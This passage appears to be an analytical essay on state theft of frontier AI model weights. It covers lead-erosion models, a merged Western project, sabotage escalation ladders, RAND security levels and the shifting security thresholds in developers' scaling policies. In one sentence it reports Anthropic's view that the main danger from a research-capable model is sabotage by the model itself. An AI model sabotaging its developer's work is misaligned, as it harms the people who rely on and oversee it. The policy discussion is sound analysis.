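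In the simple model, the lead is under two months for the first 2/(1 − k) months after the theft. This period lasts two and a half months if k is 0.2, four if it is 0.5, and nearly seven if it is 0.7. The danger Aschenbrenner describes is greatest if AI research becomes fully automated within that period. If that happens three years later, the lead will have recovered unless k is close to one or the thief has stolen again.

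However, Aschenbrenner was comparing the lead after a theft with a lead of one or two years, which the United States does not seem to have. The lags measured in 2026 were mostly between three and eight months. Unreleased models may add some months to the lead, but probably not enough to make it comfortable. A theft would shorten the lead further, though if the lead is eight months, the United States can lose at most eight months.

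These arguments disagree less than they seem to. If k is close to one, a theft could leave two powers about level for years, and neither would gain much by trying to pull ahead. If k is low and progress is slow, the leader soon recovers. The worst case for safety is in between, where the thief is close enough to frighten the leader but slow enough that the leader still expects to win. Both governments in *AI 2027* race this way, and the scenario's summary predicts that such a race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender by the weaker side.

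### A single Western project

One proposed response is to merge the leading Western laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the American lead has to be discounted for the chance that China steals the weights. A larger and safer lead could let the United States go slowly at the most dangerous stage, so speeding up early could reduce the pressure to race later.

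Pooling chips would make the merged project faster and lower the thief's k. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also suffer from bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. If its declared purpose were to beat China, politicians might find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

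Merging AI projects into one could make theft harder or easier. The merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would also be a more attractive target, and China might attack it sooner and harder. A very large project might offer more ways to break in than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to protect weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

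It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would put too much power in one place. Several Western companies with similar models can check one another and expose a rival or a government that misuses its AI. A single project would remove that check, and a small group might use it to seize power at home. Theft could prevent one project from having the world's only advanced AI, but it would give the model to a foreign government, which would not help the project's own citizens.

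### Sabotage and retaliation

A state that fears falling behind can also slow its rival down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at domination through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine that neither nuclear power could strike first without being destroyed. They think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect.

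They set out the possible attacks as a ladder, from mildest to most severe:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, secretly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
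| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Theft is an odd thing to list as sabotage, since it leaves the leader's model working as well as before, but both can reduce a lead. Suppose a thief is behind by six months of the leader's progress and moves at half the leader's speed. If the thief halts the leader's research for three months, the gap shrinks to four and a half months. A new theft would close the gap completely for the moment. It might also seem less provocative, because it wouldn't stop anyone's work.

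A theft could also change who wants to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superpower won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. A state that has just stolen the best model no longer has that disadvantage, and might be less inclined to bomb the data centre where the model was trained. The leader now has a reason to attack the thief, because each month that the thief's research is halted adds a full month to the thief's lag. At a k of 0.5, a four-month shutdown would add four months instead of the usual two.

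In *AI 2027*, the American president tries this as soon as the theft comes to light. When the cyberattacks fail, the White House asks the Pentagon for plans to strike Chinese data centres. Some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, which makes over 80% of American AI chips. That would reduce America's future chip supply and so raise China's k, even if Chinese models did not improve. Stealing weights could therefore lead to a conflict over chips and data centres.

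Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of sabotage might allow more time for safety work, but they are unsure whether states should rely on it. Methods and chips would continue to improve even if nobody could run a large data centre safely, and eventually a country might not need one. If AI projects became very hard to hack, states would have to threaten missile strikes, which would risk nuclear war. The threat also works only if each government believes the other is willing to carry it out. A government could be wrong about which building holds its rival's project, especially if the rival has started to hide it.

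Sabotage has a further weakness once a leader's weights have been stolen. Destroying a data centre would deprive the thief of chips and perhaps months of work, but it would not eliminate the model, which the thief can keep on a few hard drives elsewhere.

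## What do the two views imply for security, and what is being done?

If a stolen model soon goes out of date, a developer that wants to stay ahead should avoid any protection that slows its research much, put its effort into the next model, and guard its unpublished methods more carefully than any one set of weights. If a stolen model can carry on the research, the developer has to protect the weights before the first such model exists, because it can't get a stolen copy back. The strongest protection takes years to build, so work on it has to start long before anyone knows when that model will arrive.

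### What a slowdown costs

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepted that a 10% slowdown from tighter security could hurt a company competing with other American companies. But he argued that the United States would be better off doing research at 90% of its normal pace and keeping that work as an edge over China than going at full speed and having China steal everything.

The simple model of a lead can test this. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and adopts security measures that slow it by 10% for two years, while its rival keeps its old pace. The lead shrinks from 8 months to 5.6 and averages 6.8, which is 1.2 months less than without the measures. Without them, however, the rival might steal the newest model at the start of the two years. It would catch up at once, then fall behind again at a rate that depends on its relative pace, k. The last column shows how likely the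 theft would have to be for the expected average lead to be the same with or without the measures, assuming they were certain to prevent it.

| k | Average lead over the two years after a theft, in months | Chance of theft at which security pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure snapshot) | 6.7 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 45% |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% |

Aschenbrenner's comparison fits the last row, where the thief keeps up permanently. For a Chinese thief limited only by chips (a k of 0.2 to 0.45), the theft would have to be at least 50 to 72% likely to justify a 10% slowdown. For a pure snapshot, it would have to be almost certain. So with steady progress, a 10% slowdown is a lot to give up to protect a lead.

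The answer changes if the lead matters most at one moment, such as when AI research becomes fully automated. A thief with a k of 0.5 who steals the model three months before that moment is only 1.5 months behind when it comes. Two years of slower work would have set the leader back 2.4 months, a delay worth accepting if the theft is at least 37% likely. If the leader accepts the slowdown only in the final year, the threshold falls to 18%. A developer should therefore start early on protection that takes long to build but doesn't yet hamper research, such as secure data centres, and leave the most disruptive working rules until its models justify them.

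These figures cover only the developer's lead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon needs protection even if its theft would not reduce that lead. The figures also assume the 10% is correct, but keeping out a determined state could cost far more.

### What state-proof protection would take

RAND's SL5 benchmark gives an idea of how burdensome SL5 security would be. Under it, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and engineers can't plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault.

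RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the work could take years, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. It was also unclear how a company could protect a model this well and still offer it to customers. RAND's experts agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement. It uses special hardware to shield the weights even while the model is running, but it wasn't ready for everyday use at the time.

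In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish estimated that the research and development needed for SL5 would take perhaps five years, while Dean's guess is one year if it were a top national priority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort by more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, to write a technical standard. A first draft of an SL5 standard concentrates on buildings, hardware purchases and other work that must be planned years ahead, to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Reaching SL5 then would be too late if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, which Kokotajlo thinks slightly more likely than not, but in time if Greenblatt's estimate of 2030 or 2031 is right.

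Some people doubt that any feasible measures would stop a determined state. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states, though a few thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker. In an online discussion, one participant proposed calling security "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. Another replied that nobody would achieve that if the theft were one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities, even with everything RAND described.

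Security that only delays such a thief still has some value. In the earlier example of repeated thefts, a thief who could steal only once a year instead of twice was on average two months further behind. If the defences hold until a model is four months old, the thief starts at least four months behind instead of almost level. These defences may also prevent theft by weaker states, which could otherwise sell the weights to a country with more chips.

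Delay helps less if the thief can get the leader's methods instead. According to a separate RAND report on protecting these methods, a company can keep weights in a few secure places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. So a developer who expects stolen models to age quickly most needs to protect its methods, which are harder to contain than its weights.

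### Research ability as a trigger for security

Several developers have tied security to what their models can do in AI research. Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 security standard (a level on its own scale, not RAND's) to a model that reached it. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally understood the higher threshold to require protection against state-backed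 attackers. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the later rewriting of the policy.

In May 2025, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger at the entry-level threshold was mainly sabotage by the model itself and generally did not depend on theft.

Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that such a model would be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks, so it could seriously speed up research for a careless or hostile thief. He guessed a speed-up of about 1.5 times. The same security would have to last until the higher threshold, when he thought the speed-up might be around five times. He added that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's access, so a company that gives up on defending against insiders may not be well protected against outsiders either.

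Later measurements support him on the main point. METR's study of Anthropic implies a progress multiplier of about 1.7. In the earlier example, that would put a thief almost three months ahead of schedule, even though the model couldn't run a laboratory by itself.

The entry-level threshold also proved hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had. Two weeks later, it replaced both thresholds in version 3.0 of the policy and separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards without collective action, and cited RAND's finding on SL5.

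Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the new threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also crosses it if AI capabilities start to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research, with signs that the pace will keep rising. The doubling refers to progress, not to researchers' output. If effective training compute (more chips and better methods combined) normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

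At that point, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for threats. It recommends security of roughly SL4 for the industry but does not list it among its own plans.

Anthropic may be close to this threshold, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If the pace rises a little more, Anthropic would need about SL4 security to meet its own recommendation, but reviews reported by the Financial Times in December put it at or just below SL3.

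Even SL4 may not be enough. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backs the thieves. But SL4 isn't meant to withstand such a state's top-priority operations, and stealing a model that could replace a laboratory's researchers would surely be one.

A theft could also weaken another of Anthropic's promises. Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a model past the research threshold, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case. A rival with a stolen copy would already have such a model, so Anthropic would no longer have to wait.

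OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the company's own list of security controls, while Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels.

| Developer | What the model can do in AI research | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all its researchers, or double the pace of progress | Research projects and logging; about SL4 as a recommendation to the industry |
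| OpenAI, April 2025 | Help as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | OpenAI's "high" standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fully automate AI research | Halt development until it has defined a sufficient standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially accelerate AI progress | About SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | About SL4 |

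OpenAI made the strongest promise for full automation, but did not specify what security it would need to continue. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, recommended its security levels for the whole field. None of the three companies promised to reach SL5.

### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Karnofsky defends the 2026 rewrite mainly on grounds of feasibility. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect weights from theft by states that quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting model use so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought the necessary measures were incompatible, for the near future, with being a "high-velocity AI development company".

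He also thought a pause by one company would achieve little. Some competitors close behind would treat it as an opportunity. In his view, the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to persuade governments or other companies to stop too, so Anthropic would look alarmist.

Under the old policy, Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because announcing that it had could have forced Anthropic to stop. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He now prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable. The earlier drive for ASL-3 had led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how much data could leave its systems, though he worried that the focus on weights had taken effort away from ordinary security.

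Simple arithmetic supports Karnofsky on what a company loses by pausing. If the leader stops for eight months and its rivals don't, an eight-month lead disappears. Unlike a lead lost to a slower thief, it doesn't return once work resumes. But this argument is about how much delay one company can accept. A theft does the same harm whether or not the company could have accepted the delay needed to prevent it, and Karnofsky still considers protecting weights extremely important.

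In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments on future ones. It used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund fear that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Still, they would rather Anthropic be honest about the limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

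Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change "a matter of trust", because Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Another critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot, but he wished the original hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

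The critics have a stronger case on trust than on feasibility. None of them explained how a company could build security that keeps out state attackers within two years without slowing down a great deal. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that it shouldn't pause, but RAND had reached a similar view of how hard such security is to achieve two years earlier. If acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, then, as Williams and Freund argue, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

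### How far companies and governments have got

Companies seem to have made little progress up RAND's scale. In a 2024 talk, Ladish put most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. In 2026, attacksurfaceai placed the leading companies at roughly SL3, which fits the reviews reported in December. The comparison is rough because the assessors differed and may have had different access, but nobody has publicly placed a frontier company at SL4.

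Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* explains that companies spend too little on security because they bear only a fraction of the harm that a theft could cause. Aschenbrenner noted that they also fear losing ground to each other. A law that slowed every developer equally could solve the second problem within one country, but foreign rivals would still gain.

According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the governor of Illinois signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A general duty like this could improve ordinary security, but a state legislature can't supply the intelligence and expertise that RAND thought SL5 would need.

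The federal government has made protecting American AI official policy but has not announced what it would do to a country that stole a model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that a national security memorandum of October 2024 treated threats to American AI as a top-tier intelligence priority. They asked more than 20 experts what would do most for AI security, and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first. Such a strategy could threaten sanctions or diplomatic penalties, but no government office is currently responsible for writing one.

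Deterrence doesn't slow research, but the government has to discover the theft first, which can take years. Gekker and colleagues add that American agencies can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack but find it harder to prove in public. Declaring weights a strategic asset could also advertise their value. And a state that expects a stolen model to bring its own AI research level with America's may be willing to accept sanctions, so deterrence is probably weakest for the models that most need protecting.

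Gekker and colleagues also want the government to share secret intelligence with laboratories, help vet their staff and invest jointly in protection that no company could justify commercially. Some of these authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories and could profit from several of the recommendations. The case for government help doesn't depend on these authors, because it follows from the gap Nevo describes between a company's losses and everyone else's.

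It is hard to tell how much the US government has done. The Trump administration has a framework for frontier models but had not released it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, so they couldn't judge whether it would make those models' developers protect the weights. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged the government to treat these companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.
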